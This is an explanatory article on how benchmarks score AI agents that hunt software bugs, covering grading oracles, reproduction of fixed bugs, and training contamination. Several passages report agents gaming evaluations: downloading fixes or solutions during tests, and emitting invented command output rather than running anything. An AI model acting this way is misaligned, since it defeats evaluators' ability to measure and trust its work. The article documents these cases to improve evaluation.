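# Benchmarks for AI agents that find software bugs: known bugs, recall, and the bugs no model finds

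## What does a bug-finding benchmark measure?

A software bug is a fault that makes a program behave incorrectly. Programmers look for bugs by reading code, writing tests and running fuzzers, tools that feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. AI agents now look for bugs too. Here, an agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools to read files and run code, and choosing each step after looking at the result of the last. A bug-finding benchmark consists of programs with known bugs and rules for scoring how many of those bugs an agent finds. Nobody can directly measure how well an agent finds bugs that are still unknown, so the score serves as a proxy.

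### Bugs, invariants and oracles

*Automatic Software Repair* (2018), a bibliography of research on programs that repair code, defines a bug as a difference between the expected behaviour of a program run and what actually happened. By this definition, a bug exists only if someone expected different behaviour, and programmers leave many of their expectations unwritten.

Suppose a text-compression library has a function `pack`, which replaces each run of the same letter with the letter and a count, so that "aaaab" becomes "a4b1". A second function, `unpack`, reverses the process. Each letter and each count takes up one byte of memory, which can hold whole numbers only up to 255. When a text contains 300 a's in a row, the count wraps round to 44 (300 minus 256), and `unpack` returns 44 a's. The other 256 a's are lost, but the program does not crash or print an error.

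This is a logic bug, a bug that breaks a rule the program should obey, often without causing a crash. A rule that should always hold in a program is called an invariant. Here, the invariant is that unpacking a packed text returns the original. The text with 300 a's is a trigger input, meaning an input that exposes the bug when the program runs. *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, also describes logic bugs as conflicts with implicit rules and notes that they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

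Suppose `pack` has a second fault. It reserves only as much memory for its result as the original text takes up. That is enough for "aaaab", but "abc" becomes "a1b1c1", which is twice as long, so `pack` writes the last three bytes into memory it never reserved. The function may still return the right answer. Ali (2026) writes in *The Sanitizers Handbook* that some of the most dangerous failures come from programs that appear to work correctly. Programmers therefore compile such code with a sanitizer, which adds checks to the program that stop it and report the fault when, for example, it writes outside its memory.

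The two faults violate different kinds of properties. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) separates universal properties such as memory safety, which every program should have, from properties specific to a single program. A sanitizer can enforce universal properties in any program. The rule that `unpack` must reverse `pack` is specific to one program, so no general tool contains it.

A library does nothing until another program calls it, so a tester also needs a harness, a small program that passes an input to the library under test. The tester needs an oracle as well, the check that decides whether a run has shown a bug. The sanitizer's report is enough for the memory fault, but somebody has to write an oracle for the lost letters, for instance by extending the harness to unpack the packed text and compare the result with the original. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction*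 (2026) notes that oracles based on crashes, hangs and sanitizer reports need no specification and suit long automated campaigns, but can miss silent faults.

Oracles are scarce because for most programs nobody knows the right output in advance. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews the partial solutions that testers use instead. A tester can state a condition that every output must meet, compare two related runs of the same program, or run two programs that should agree and treat any disagreement as a possible bug. *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) describes a real bug that shows why these methods are useful. An older version of the Rust programming language's regular-expression library searched the text "zabb" for the pattern `.abb|b` and returned "b", although the whole text matches. A tester would notice the error only with the correct answer from another source, such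 as a slower and simpler implementation of the same search.

### How an agent searches

The software around the model, which supplies the tools, the prompts and the budget, is called a scaffold, and it can be simple. In work published in February 2026, Anthropic put Claude into a virtual machine with current versions of open-source projects, standard utilities, debuggers and fuzzers, and gave it no special instructions on how to use the tools. Other researchers build more elaborate scaffolds.

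*FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026) uses a scaffold in which the agent fetches the task description, reads the source code and writes a candidate input. A tool then runs that input three times through a harness with a sanitizer and returns the raw output, which the agent uses to plan its next attempt. Given `pack`, an agent might notice that the count occupies a single byte, suspect a problem with counts above 255, write a text with 300 a's and run it.

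An agent can stop once it triggers a crash, but to find a logic bug it must first work out the rule the code should follow. The agent in *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) infers properties from code and documentation and writes them as tests. A testing framework then generates inputs in search of a counterexample. Anthropic lists type annotations, function names and comments among the material this agent reads. In the invented library, the names `pack` and `unpack` would suggest the invariant.

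### Four different tasks

Researchers have tested language models on at least four different tasks, all called bug finding or vulnerability finding. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can exploit.

| Task | What it would be for `pack` | What counts as success | Tests discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a given function | "Is this function faulty?" | The right verdict | No |
| Reproducing a described bug | "`pack` loses long runs. Write a text that shows it." | A trigger input for that bug | No |
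| Finding a known bug without a description | "Find bugs in this library." | The known bug is among the findings | Yes |
| Open search | "Find bugs in this library." | Any real bug | Yes |

In the earliest evaluations, according to Sheng and colleagues, a model judged whether a single function contained a defect. They object that a yes-or-no verdict cannot show whether the model understood the defect, and that a single function is far simpler than a real project. This kind of evaluation also doesn't test whether the model can search a project for bugs, since somebody has already chosen the function to examine.

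Reproducing a described bug is a serious test of skill, but it is also the task people most easily confuse with discovery. In its standard form, the CyberGym benchmark gives an agent the code and a written description of a vulnerability, and the agent must produce an input that triggers it. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models' scores on CyberGym rose from under 20% at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. It calls this finding vulnerabilities, although the written description already gives the agent some of what it would otherwise have to find.

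*SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 real bugs from 200 web applications. The agents received the code, the running application and one sentence that named only a product area, and they had to find the bug and repair it. Five agents succeeded on between 35% and 51.5% of the tasks. When the same five received a description of the bug and of the expected behaviour, each passed about 96%. They could nearly always make the repair, so the score without the description mostly measures whether they found the bug.

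One of these tasks shows that finding a bug requires recognising it as well as reaching it. In Focalboard, a project-board tool, a board that one user shares with another never appears in the second user's sidebar. Yao and colleagues inspected four agents on this task, and all four reached the empty sidebar. Two recognised a bug and fixed it. GPT-6 Astra moved on, while Claude Opus 5 concluded that the behaviour was intended because, according to the project's existing tests, the sidebar should not change. Mughal and Bilal warn about using the current code or its tests as the oracle in this way, because doing so can reveal later changes but not a fault that is already there.

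A benchmark can give an agent no description of the bug, a full one, or something in between. This literature calls a setting blind if the agent gets only the code, and informed if it also gets a hint, such as the invariant that is broken. Zhang, Ji and colleagues, who built the security benchmark BountyBench, gave their agents one of four levels of information: nothing, the general category of the weakness, the category and the title of the original bug report, or the whole report. With the models of that time (GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among them), agents often tied when they had little information and differed more when they had a lot. Zhang and colleagues expected this pattern to reverse once models mastered the tasks with a lot of information. The results of Yao and colleagues fit that expectation, since their five agents are 16.5 percentage points apart without a description and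 half a point apart with one.

The two discovery tasks can look identical to the agent, but they are scored differently. Sheng and colleagues argue that a benchmark with a single target ignores valid crashes elsewhere in the program, so they favor open search and count every distinct crash an agent produces. However, a crash count doesn't show what share of the bugs the agent found, which would require a list of bugs to compare with. It can also count one bug twice if the agent reaches it by two routes through the code, and it misses bugs that cause no crash, such as the lost letters in `pack`.

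### Recall and precision

The reference set is the list of known bugs that a benchmark scores against. Recall is the share of the reference set that the agent finds. Precision is the share of the agent's reports that are correct or, in a narrower sense, that match the reference set.

Suppose a library has 20 known bugs and an agent submits 50 reports, 8 of which match a known bug, each a different one. Recall is 8 out of 20, or 40%. Precision against the known bugs is 8 out of 50, or 16%. The other 42 reports may be false alarms or real bugs that nobody had recorded. The benchmark gives the same score whether 16% of the agent's reports are correct or all of them are.

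Unrecorded bugs are common enough for this to matter. When matklad wrote a fuzzer to find the regular-expression bug described above, it first found a different bug in the same version. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) scored agents against 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 projects had fixed over 18 months. A panel of language models, which the researchers checked against a human grader, confirmed 84% of the findings outside that set as real bugs. At that rate, about 35 of the 42 unmatched reports in the example would be real bugs, and 86% of all 50 reports would be correct instead of 16%.

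Paina and colleagues also estimate the precision a perfect agent could reach. Extrapolating from the pace of repairs, they expect maintainers to fix roughly 5,200 to 9,400 bugs from the same versions of the code within five to ten years. An agent that reported exactly those bugs would have a precision of only 26% to 47%, because the reference set contains just 2,457 of them. Low precision against an incomplete reference set can even be a sign that an agent finds more valid bugs. In *Active-SWE* (2026), human experts compared agents' valid findings with the recorded bugs. Of the valid bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 found, 48% were on record. GPT-5.5 found more than twice as many valid bugs, but only 9.6% of them were on record.

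Recall does not have this problem, because the 40% in the example stays the same whatever the other 42 reports turn out to be. Jiang, Chen and Chen (2026) put recall first in *GBQA*, a benchmark of 30 small games with 124 confirmed bugs, for a more practical reason. They argue that the search is meant to cover as many defects as possible, and that missing a bug is worse than filing a spurious report, because a missed bug may reach users, whereas human reviewers can efficiently filter out a spurious report.

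The second half of that argument is weaker. Recall alone rewards volume, so an agent that reported every line of a library as faulty would score 100%. The construction of GBQA shows roughly how much work filtering takes. Three professional testers each judged 378 candidate bugs and together rejected 254, so confirming 124 bugs took 1,134 individual judgements, or about nine per bug. The testers agreed closely, so people can evidently filter reliably, but this is harder to do at scale. Anthropic's scans of important open-source software produced more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months, of which people had reviewed about 6,000, and the company says human capacity is its bottleneck.

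Even a correct report can be a burden. In *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*, Keles (2026), a testing researcher who filed more than 500 bug reports in a month, raises the suspicion that bugs billions of users never hit may not have been important. It is therefore hard to judge an agent's usefulness from its recall without knowing how many reports it produced.

### Why the bugs have to be known

Reviewers who check an agent's reports one by one can count the false alarms but not the missed bugs, which leave no report to check. Regehr and Livinskii faced the same problem in *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, which tests Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler's optimisations preserve a function's behaviour. They tested for false alarms by running Alive2 on many optimisations and examining each error it reported. To test for missed alarms, they needed pairs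 of functions known to behave differently, and the compiler made too few mistakes to supply them. So they generated random functions, changed each one slightly and kept only the pairs that gave different results for at least one input.

Nobody can list all the bugs in a real program. SQLite, a database with a reputation for having very few bugs, had one in its change-logging code from 2010 onwards. According to the software-testing company Antithesis, SQLite's developers were apparently unaware of it until 2026. They never reproduced it in ordinary operation and had to add test code that forces the right conditions. A list of SQLite's bugs made in 2025 would have lacked this one, and no reader could have noticed. Recall over all the bugs in a program can't be calculated because the total is unknown, so a benchmark can only measure recall against a reference set.

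Known bugs come from two sources. PROBE and SWEeper-Bench draw on bugs that a project's maintainers have fixed, since a fix is evidence that the earlier version contained the bug. GBQA uses bugs planted on purpose in the working code of its games.

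## How is a fixed bug turned into a test?

To turn a fixed bug into a test, researchers find the exact change that fixed it, get the old version of the program running again, confirm that the bug still occurs, and remove anything that would give it away. Then they need an oracle that detects when an agent triggers the bug. A mistake at any step affects the agents' scores and looks like a weakness or strength of the model.

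### Finding the fix

The largest source of fixed bugs is OSS-Fuzz, a service Google has used since 2016 to run fuzzers on open-source projects. When a fuzzer makes a project crash, OSS-Fuzz stores the input that caused it, reports the crash to the developers and retests the input on newer versions, usually once a day. When the input stops crashing the program, OSS-Fuzz marks the bug as fixed.

At that point, nobody knows which change fixed the bug. *ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 6,138 reproducible bugs from 311 C and C++ projects, gives an example from ImageMagick, an image-editing program. OSS-Fuzz confirmed one fix at a commit (a recorded change to the code) that only updated the project's list of changes. The real fix was among 14 commits that changed 83 files. To find it, Mei and colleagues build the version in the middle of the range, run the trigger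 input on it, keep the half of the range in which the crash disappears, and repeat. With 14 commits, this takes about four builds.

If researchers skip this search and compare two versions further apart, the newer one also contains other repairs, and a difference between them can no longer be attributed to one bug. The commit recorded as the fix may also not fix the bug. For a memory fault in the image library libheif, OSS-Fuzz recorded a commit that only edited a README file, and the actual repair came almost two years later. Mei and colleagues found errors in about 1,500 of 10,440 OSS-Fuzz records, or 14.5%. In more than 300 cases, the stored input still crashed the newest version of the program.

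Searching by trigger input can also identify the wrong fix, because a change to the harness or compiler settings can stop the crash while leaving the bug in the code. After inspecting a sample of 300 bugs by hand, Mei and colleagues estimate that 89.4% of the fixes they located are right, and most of the wrong ones only suppressed the crash. About a quarter of ARVO's entries also share a fix with another entry, often because two fuzzers reached the same bug by different routes. A benchmark that kept them all would count some bugs several times in its reference set.

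### Rebuilding the old version

Next, researchers check out the code as it stood just before the fix and compile it. Version-control systems keep old source code, but it often no longer compiles.

Mei and colleagues describe three reasons why rebuilding an old version of a program can fail. First, most programs need code from other projects, and that code has since changed. ImageMagick, for example, relies on 15 separate components, and build instructions from the time of the bug tend to fail with the current versions. Second, build scripts download files from addresses that no longer exist. When PCRE, a regular-expression library, moved to a new host, every old script that fetched it from the previous address stopped working. Third, many scripts download and compile in the same step, so a small correction to one part can break another.

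ARVO's software changes only the download commands in old scripts. It fetches each component as it was at the time of the bug and replaces dead addresses with working ones. Eight years of bugs required only 53 address replacements. To measure the effect, Mei and colleagues drew 100 bugs at random from OSS-Fuzz and tried to reproduce each one with OSS-Fuzz's own tool and with ARVO's.

| Components in the project | Bugs | Reproduced by OSS-Fuzz's tool | Reproduced by ARVO |
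|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 27 | 41 |
| 2 to 4 | 29 | 10 | 19 |
| 5 or more | 24 | 0 | 21 |
| All | 100 | 37 | 81 |

OSS-Fuzz's tool resets the main project to the old version but leaves the other components at their current versions, and it failed on every project with five or more components. Removing control over component versions from ARVO caused the largest drop in reproduced bugs, from 81 to 46. The number fell to 50 without the matching system environment and to 54 without the repaired addresses.

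A benchmark built without this work would therefore consist mostly of simple programs, and recall on it would be weak evidence about large ones. But the work takes a lot of computing. The last full rebuild of ARVO, including the search for fixes, took about four weeks on a server with 192 processor cores. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the job to coding agents, which adjust the build until the old program fails in the way the original report describes. An agent could fake this by writing down the expected error, so it must save the output it actually captured, and a separate program repeats the run.

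### Checking the trigger input

A program may compile without reproducing the bug, so researchers rerun the reference trigger input and keep a case only if the input still triggers the bug. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), like ARVO, required the input to crash the version before the fix but not the version after it. For FuzzingBrain-Bench, Sheng and colleagues ran each input three times and kept the case only if all three runs crashed in the same way.

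Without this check, a benchmark can contain untriggerable cases, and agents will lose points on them because nobody can solve them as set up. Such cases are not rare. In nearly half of ARVO's failed reproductions, the program compiled, but the recorded input did not behave as OSS-Fuzz had reported. Mei and colleagues also tried their method on 100 Linux kernel bugs and reproduced 78. Two of the rest failed to compile, and the other 20 ran but never crashed within the time limit, typically because the bug depended on the exact timing of parallel operations.

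The check also limits ARVO to bugs that crash reliably, so recall on its cases doesn't cover logic bugs that cause no crash or bugs that appear only with certain timing. The check is somewhat loose, because Mei and colleagues did not require the crash's type and memory address to match the original report, even though an old input can crash a rebuilt program through a different bug.

Each of these cases targets one known bug, although the program may contain many others. To get many known bugs in one program, researchers can undo old fixes in a single version of it. Mei and colleagues tried this with 177 past bugs in Ghostscript, which processes PDF and PostScript files, and succeeded with 45. In 27 of the 132 failures, the code had changed too much to simply reverse the fix, and in 42 the old input no longer triggered the bug. In the remaining 63, a shallower bug crashed the program before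 the input could reach the deeper one. An agent can run into the same obstacle, since an input that should expose a deep bug may trigger only the shallow crash.

### Removing the answers

A project's version history contains the fix, and the bug report usually describes the fault. Sheng and colleagues remove both from the container where the agent works, along with the reference input that triggers the bug. They give the cases neutral names such as avro-03, include no repaired version and run every shell command without network access. The agent also cannot run a fuzzer on the program used to grade it, because its score would then depend on how long it was allowed to fuzz.

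In early runs by Lee and colleagues, agents had network access, and GPT-5.5 solved 122 of 137 cases from the Linux kernel. The logs showed agents opening the commit with the fix, downloading the fix and, in one case, downloading the original trigger program. In new runs without network access, GPT-5.5 solved 106 cases, and GPT-5.4 fell from 105 to 72. They also made the grading stricter between the two rounds, so the drops do not measure the effect of network access alone. Deleting files does not help if a model memorised the bug in training, which is one reason some researchers plant new bugs.

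An informed task also needs a hint. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 turn the developers' message about each fix into a short description of the bug, with a median length of 24 words. They dropped cases whose message was too vague or covered several fixes. If the message is about a different bug, the description misleads the agent. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) compared all the materials for CyberGym's 1,507 cases. They concluded that in 110 cases the description and the recorded fix match each other but concern a different bug from the one in the reference crash report.

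### Three ways of grading

The last step is to define the oracle. Some benchmarks ask for a written report and have a language model match it with the known bugs. The others run the agent's input and can judge the result in at least three ways. They can require a crash in the old version and none in the repaired one, require the two versions to give different results, or count any reproducible crash the agent has not already produced.

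The invented text-compression library shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose its maintainers publish a new version that fixes three bugs. `pack` now reserves enough memory for texts such as "abc". It also splits a run of 300 a's into one of 255 and one of 45, so no letters disappear. `unpack`, which used to read past the end of a packed text if the last count was missing, now returns an error. The maintainers overlooked the function `pack_file`, which contains a copy of the code that caused the memory fault in `pack`. A benchmark compares the old version with the new one, and its known bug is the memory fault in `pack`. An agent submits four inputs. In the table, the two crash rules use a sanitizer, and the comparison of results does not.

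| Input | What it triggers | Crash before, none after | Different results | Any new crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "abc", given to `pack` | The known bug | Credited | Not credited | Credited |
| 300 a's, given to `pack` | The lost letters | Not credited | Credited | Not credited |
| A packed text without its last count | The fault in `unpack` | Credited | Credited | Credited |
| "abc", given to `pack_file` | The overlooked copy | Not credited | Not credited | Credited |

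All four inputs expose real bugs, yet no rule credits all four. No rule credits only the known bug either.

### Crash before the fix, none after

CyberGym uses the first rule. It has 1,507 cases from 188 projects, of which 1,368 come from ARVO and 139 are more recent additions. The median program has about 387,000 lines of code, and the median fix changes seven lines. The rule takes little effort to apply and needs no human judgement, but it works only if the fix is complete and is the only relevant difference between the two versions.

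If the developers repaired a second bug between the two versions, an agent can trigger that bug and get credit for the known one, as the third input in the table shows. Ding and Wu found a real example in HarfBuzz, a library that arranges text for display. The known bug concerns one kind of table in a font file. The agent's input contained no such table and crashed a different part of the library. The input still passed because the developers had also repaired that part before the "after" version.

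To see how often this happens, Ding and Wu ran the model GLM-5.3 once on every case and examined its final inputs. The rule accepted 1,286 of them, a score of 85.3%. They judged that 89 of these had triggered some other bug, and they could not tell for another 10. Counting only the inputs that triggered the known bug, the score was 78.8%. Wrong descriptions explain part of the gap. Where the description and the fix belonged to a different bug, 28 of 70 accepted inputs missed the target bug. But 39 of 1,052 accepted inputs also missed it where the materials were consistent, so better descriptions alone would not eliminate these misses.

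An incomplete fix causes the opposite error, as with `pack_file`. The rawspeed library, which reads raw image files from digital cameras, had a bug in how it decoded pixels at the end of a row. The developers added the missing check for red and blue pixels but forgot the green ones. GLM-5.3's input triggered the known bug in the old version, but it also crashed the repaired version in the same function, so the rule rejected it. Ding and Wu judged that 20 of the 149 final inputs that crashed both versions had triggered the known bug.

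In this run, the rule wrongly accepted more inputs than it wrongly rejected. By their count, 1,207 inputs triggered the known bug, or 80.1% of all cases, compared with the official 85.3%. These numbers depend partly on a language model, which compared the causes of the crashes when the crash reports were inconclusive. Nobody has independently validated its judgments.

It is harder to say how many of CyberGym's fixes are incomplete. Wang and colleagues started from the 759 agent inputs that crashed a repaired version. They confirmed 18 incomplete fixes and replaced the "after" versions in those cases with later ones. The inputs also led them to nine previously unknown bugs that were still present in the newest versions. Ding and Wu mostly read the code instead and counted 178 incomplete fixes. They did not run an input for each of these, and deciding whether two similar faults are one bug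 or two takes judgement. Still, their labels are correlated with how often inputs crash both versions. In the 205 cases where they saw a matching fault left in the repaired version, 28.3% of GLM-5.3's inputs crashed both versions, compared with 5.5% in the cases they labelled consistent.

An earlier version of *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also counted an input as a success if it crashed the repaired program, whatever it did to the unrepaired one. That rule would have given credit for `pack_file`. The paper reported such successes separately from reproductions of the known bug.

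The stricter rule fits a task where the agent knows which bug to look for. It fits CyberGym's blind level less well, because the agent may look for any bug there but usually scores nothing if it finds a real bug other than the intended one. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, succeeded on 3.5% of cases at this level and on 9.4% when given a description. Some of that difference may come from the rule rather than the difficulty of the search.

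### Different results

A grading rule based on crashes can't give credit for finding the bug that loses letters, because that bug doesn't crash the program. For logic bugs that developers have already repaired, such as the historical ones on which Anthropic tested language models in December 2026, a grader can run the buggy and repaired versions on the same input and compare the results. Given 300 a's, the old library returns 44 after packing and unpacking, and the new one returns all 300. The repaired version supplies the right answer, so nobody has to write down the invariant. Regehr and Livinskii selected their pairs of functions by the same kind of comparison.

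This rule misses bugs that don't change the output. Both versions turn "abc" into "a1b1c1", even though the old one writes into memory it never reserved. Adding a sanitizer would catch this by stopping the old version with an error report. The rule would still miss any part of a bug that an incomplete fix leaves behind, because both versions would give the same wrong output.

The more serious risk is that the rule counts harmless differences as bugs found. Suppose the new version of the library also put a version number at the start of every packed text. Then every input would produce a different result, and an agent could pass by submitting a single letter. Comparing the unpacked texts would prevent this, but whoever builds the benchmark has to notice the change first. Some programs also include the time or a random number in their output, so the output varies between runs of the same code.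 The grader needs to run each version several times and ignore whatever varies. A difference also doesn't show which version is right. If the new version introduced a bug of its own, an input that exposes it would count as finding a bug in the old one.

### Any new crash

FuzzingBrain-Bench does not use a repaired version. Sheng and colleagues first designed it around one known bug per case, but they decided to count other faults too because the models often found them. Its 77 cases come from 43 projects, with 68 cases in C or C++ and nine in Java. In 45 cases, the original bug is a memory fault. The original bugs in the other cases include requests for far too much memory and unhandled errors that stop Java programs.

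To count crashes, the grader gives each one a signature made up of the type of fault and up to three function names from the chain of calls that led to it. A signature counts only if all three runs of the input produce it and the agent has not produced it before. The grader ignores crashes in the harness itself. The score for a case is the number of signatures, capped at three, multiplied by a difficulty factor from 1 to 5. The factor depends on how well three Claude models did on the case, and the benchmark then uses it to score those same models, which Sheng and colleagues acknowledge is circular.

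An incomplete fix cannot distort this score because the score doesn't depend on fixes. The main source of error is the signature. If three functions of the invented library all call `pack`, an agent can send "abc" through each of them and collect three signatures for one memory fault. Sheng and colleagues accept this because finding the true cause of every crash would take too much manual work, and the maximum of three limits the overcounting. Conversely, two separate bugs with the same type of fault and the same function names count as one.

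Ding and Wu's results suggest how often one bug produces different signatures. They used a similar signature, made up of the type of fault and three steps in the chain of calls. Of the 1,187 accepted inputs that in their judgement triggered the known bug, 782 had the same signature as the reference crash. The other 405, about a third, had a different or incomplete one. Benchmarks that use the crash report to identify the target can therefore reject valid finds, and a stricter match rejects more of them. *SEC-bench* (2025), for example, accepts an input only if it produces the expected sanitizer report.

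Requiring crashes to be reproducible also excludes some real bugs. Sheng and colleagues describe an input that makes a program call the same functions repeatedly until it runs out of memory. The program crashed every time, but at different points in the cycle, so the crash signature kept changing and the crash did not count.

A more basic limitation for measuring recall is that agents earn credit for crashes in general, so an agent can get the maximum score for a case without triggering the bug the researchers used to build it.

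### Three versions and a judge

SEC-bench Pro uses more evidence to reduce the errors of the crash rules. Lee and colleagues built its first edition in May 2026 from 183 bugs in two JavaScript engines, the programs that run web pages' code. Of these bugs, 103 were in V8, Chrome's engine, and 80 were in SpiderMonkey, Firefox's engine. Each bug had a public report with a trigger input and a link to the fix. Coding agents rebuilt the old versions, and a case entered the benchmark only if the input reproduced the reported crash before the fix and did not reproduce it in any run after the fix.

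The agents are told which source files to examine, what type of bug to look for and what kind of error to expect. They get no fuzzing harness and have to write a program that the engine will run. Lee and colleagues argue that a harness gives an agent a narrow entry point to the code, where it can keep changing a few bytes until something breaks, whereas people who look for bugs have to work out from the code how to reach them. In the first edition, no agent solved as many as 40% of the cases on either engine. GPT-5.5 solved 58% of the 344 cases in a later edition, 137 of which came from the Linux kernel.

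The grader runs every input on the old version, the fixed version and the newest version. A language model then reads the input and all the output and decides whether the known bug caused the crash in the old version. Lee and colleagues checked by hand every input that this judge accepted and every input it rejected that had crashed the old version. They used the corrected verdicts to compare several graders on the same runs. The table gives the total number of solved cases across six combinations of model and scaffold, and separate counts for two of them on V8.

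| Grader | All six | GPT-5.4 on V8 | Claude Opus 4.6 on V8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by hand | 464 | 36 | 23 |
| Any crash of the old version | 581 | 42 | 42 |
| Crash before, clean exit after | 289 | 16 | 17 |
| Language-model judge | 455 | 36 | 23 |

GPT-5.4 is clearly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on V8 by the checked verdicts. The two tie if any crash counts, and Claude Opus 4.6 leads by one case if the repaired version has to exit cleanly. The choice of grader can therefore change both the agents' scores and their ranking.

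The before-and-after rule rejected 204 of the 464 real successes and wrongly credited 29. In the CyberGym run, most errors were wrongly credited successes instead. The difference probably comes from the programs tested and the exact rule used. A repaired browser engine may stop an input with an ordinary error message, which counts as a failure under a rule that requires a clean exit. In other cases, a related bug still crashed the repaired version, or the run broke off for technical reasons. Checking the newest version as well did not solve the problem. When Lee and colleagues accepted any crash of the old version that disappeared in the repaired version, the newest version or both, the rule still credited 61 wrong successes, because it had no way to identify which bug had caused the crash.

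A grader also has to set the conditions under which an input runs. At first, Lee and colleagues ran all inputs for the Linux kernel with administrator rights, although an ordinary user can trigger 98 of the 137 bugs. When they reran GPT-5.5's 73 successes on those 98 cases with an ordinary user's rights, 49 no longer worked. They then made ordinary user rights a requirement of the task and ran the agent again, and it solved 78 of the 98. Most of the 49 failures therefore probably occurred because the original task let the agent rely on administrator rights.

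## Why plant bugs instead of using real ones?

The public code and text used to train a language model may include the fix for a bug and the report that explains it. When a benchmark's bugs or fixes appear in a model's training data, researchers call this contamination. An agent may score well on a contaminated benchmark because its model memorized the bugs, and the agent's recall is then a poor measure of how it would do on new code.

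Evaluators can rarely tell from an agent's answer whether it remembered a bug or found it. Suppose the maintainers of the text-compression library publicly reported in 2024 that `pack` loses letters when a run is longer than 255. Two years later, an agent receives the old code and tries a run of 300 a's. It may have remembered the report, but a programmer who noticed that the count is stored in one byte would try the same thing.

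Some researchers plant new bugs because a model cannot have memorized a bug that was created after it was trained. The risk is that planted bugs differ from the ones programmers make by accident.

### How much do models remember?

Some models can write out benchmark questions that are not in their prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test for this on base models, which have had only the first stage of training. The researchers gave a model one benchmark question and let it keep writing after its answer. On HumanEval, an old set of short programming problems, one model wrote out the next problems in their original order. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval's problems in full, including the reference answers, and Hy3-preview-Base reproduced 6.7%.

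Such a strict count misses partial memorization. A model that has memorized only that `pack` fails above 255 could pass the test, even though it could not recite the bug report.

*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a leakage rate of about 14% on an older security benchmark. It takes the figure from *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which credits a 2024 study of a hacking agent called EnIGMA. The benchmark was InterCode-CTF, a collection of 100 puzzles from a practice site for high-school students. To solve each puzzle, an agent must find a secret string called the flag. In 38.4% of its runs, the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote commands and their supposed output in a single response without running anything. The made-up output could contain the correct flag, and the study put the rate of leaked solutions at 14.1%. Peng and colleagues suggest that the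 model may have known the answers because the puzzles were old.

Public answers do not always raise scores. *AICrypto* (2025) tested models on 85 cryptography puzzles with official solutions online and 65 without. The models did no better on the first group and tended to do worse. However, the two groups may differ in difficulty, and competitors may have posted their own solutions to the other 65.

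These numbers don't cover bugs in software libraries. A model only has to repeat a flag, which is a short string, but an agent that remembers a library bug must still write an input that triggers it. Remembering the bug can still help the agent work out where to look. In the web-application tests by Yao and colleagues, a description of the bug made a large difference, and an agent that remembers a bug report effectively has such a description already.

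### Defences against memory

One defence is to use only bugs disclosed after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Peng and colleagues list several security benchmarks that rely on dates. In one, 73% of the 15 vulnerabilities became public after GPT-4's cutoff. Cybench, a collection of harder hacking puzzles, uses competitions from 2022 to 2024. Models released in 2026 were probably trained on text from all of those years. Peng and colleagues conclude that a time window can delay contamination but cannot eliminate it.

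A cutoff also makes the reference set small, since only the latest bugs qualify. Each new generation of models must then be tested on new bugs, so its scores are hard to compare with the last generation's. The disclosure date can also mislead, because maintainers sometimes publish a fix in the code before anyone reports the bug publicly.

Researchers can also ask a model about a bug without giving it the code, as Anthropic did with 21 library bugs. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues tried a similar check in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), after their agents solved 95% of the 85 InterCode-CTF puzzles they used. They told an agent to submit flags without solving the puzzles, and it got nine right. Seven of those took only one or two turns, which the researchers took as a sign that the puzzles were easy. They had also seen an agent use a web address from a different puzzle and submit that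 puzzle's flag. They thought OpenAI's models had probably trained on part of the benchmark, but the experiment did not settle the question.

The same ambiguity would arise with bugs. A model that never read the report about `pack` could still guess that a program storing counts might mishandle long runs. And a model that can't describe a bug when asked may still recognise it when shown the code.

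Peng and colleagues mention researchers who also search agents' logs for steps that do not follow from anything the agent has seen, since such steps may mean that it is recalling a bug report. For example, an agent would look suspicious if it tried 300 a's before opening the file that contains `pack`. This method would miss an agent that opened the file first and then recalled the report.

Removing the version history and network access stops an agent from looking up the answer during the test, but it doesn't prevent contamination in training. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, treats the two as separate problems because an agent can look up an answer even when the bug is newer than the model. In November 2025, CAISI published the results of a search of its own test logs. GPT-5 had used online solutions to solve Cybench puzzles three times, and an older model, o3, had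 done so once. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, o3 had looked up a later version of the code in two of 498 tasks.

CAISI notes that its search may have missed cases. It also found that it had left one puzzle's solution in a configuration file that agents could open. Even without network access, agents can find an answer that is inside the test environment.

The remaining option is to create tasks that have no published answer. The security company XBOW paid testing firms to write 104 new hacking puzzles and kept them secret until their release. It also put a marker string in the files so that people can check whether the puzzles later appear in training data. Shi and colleagues build new tasks from existing programs. They run a fuzzer on a program until it reaches code it had not reached before, hide the input that got there, and ask an agent to construct one that reaches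 the same place. Their best agent succeeded in 55.0% of 60 tasks when it received feedback on how close it was. This tests a skill that bug finding requires, but the agent doesn't have to recognise that anything is wrong.

### Early tools for planting bugs

When bugs are planted, the agent still has to find a fault, but the fault is one that researchers inserted. Researchers tested fuzzers this way years before they tested language models. LAVA, which Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues published in 2016, plants memory faults in C programs. It runs a program on a valid input and tracks where each byte of the input goes. It looks for bytes that the program reads but hardly uses, then inserts code that accesses the wrong memory when those bytes have a particular value.

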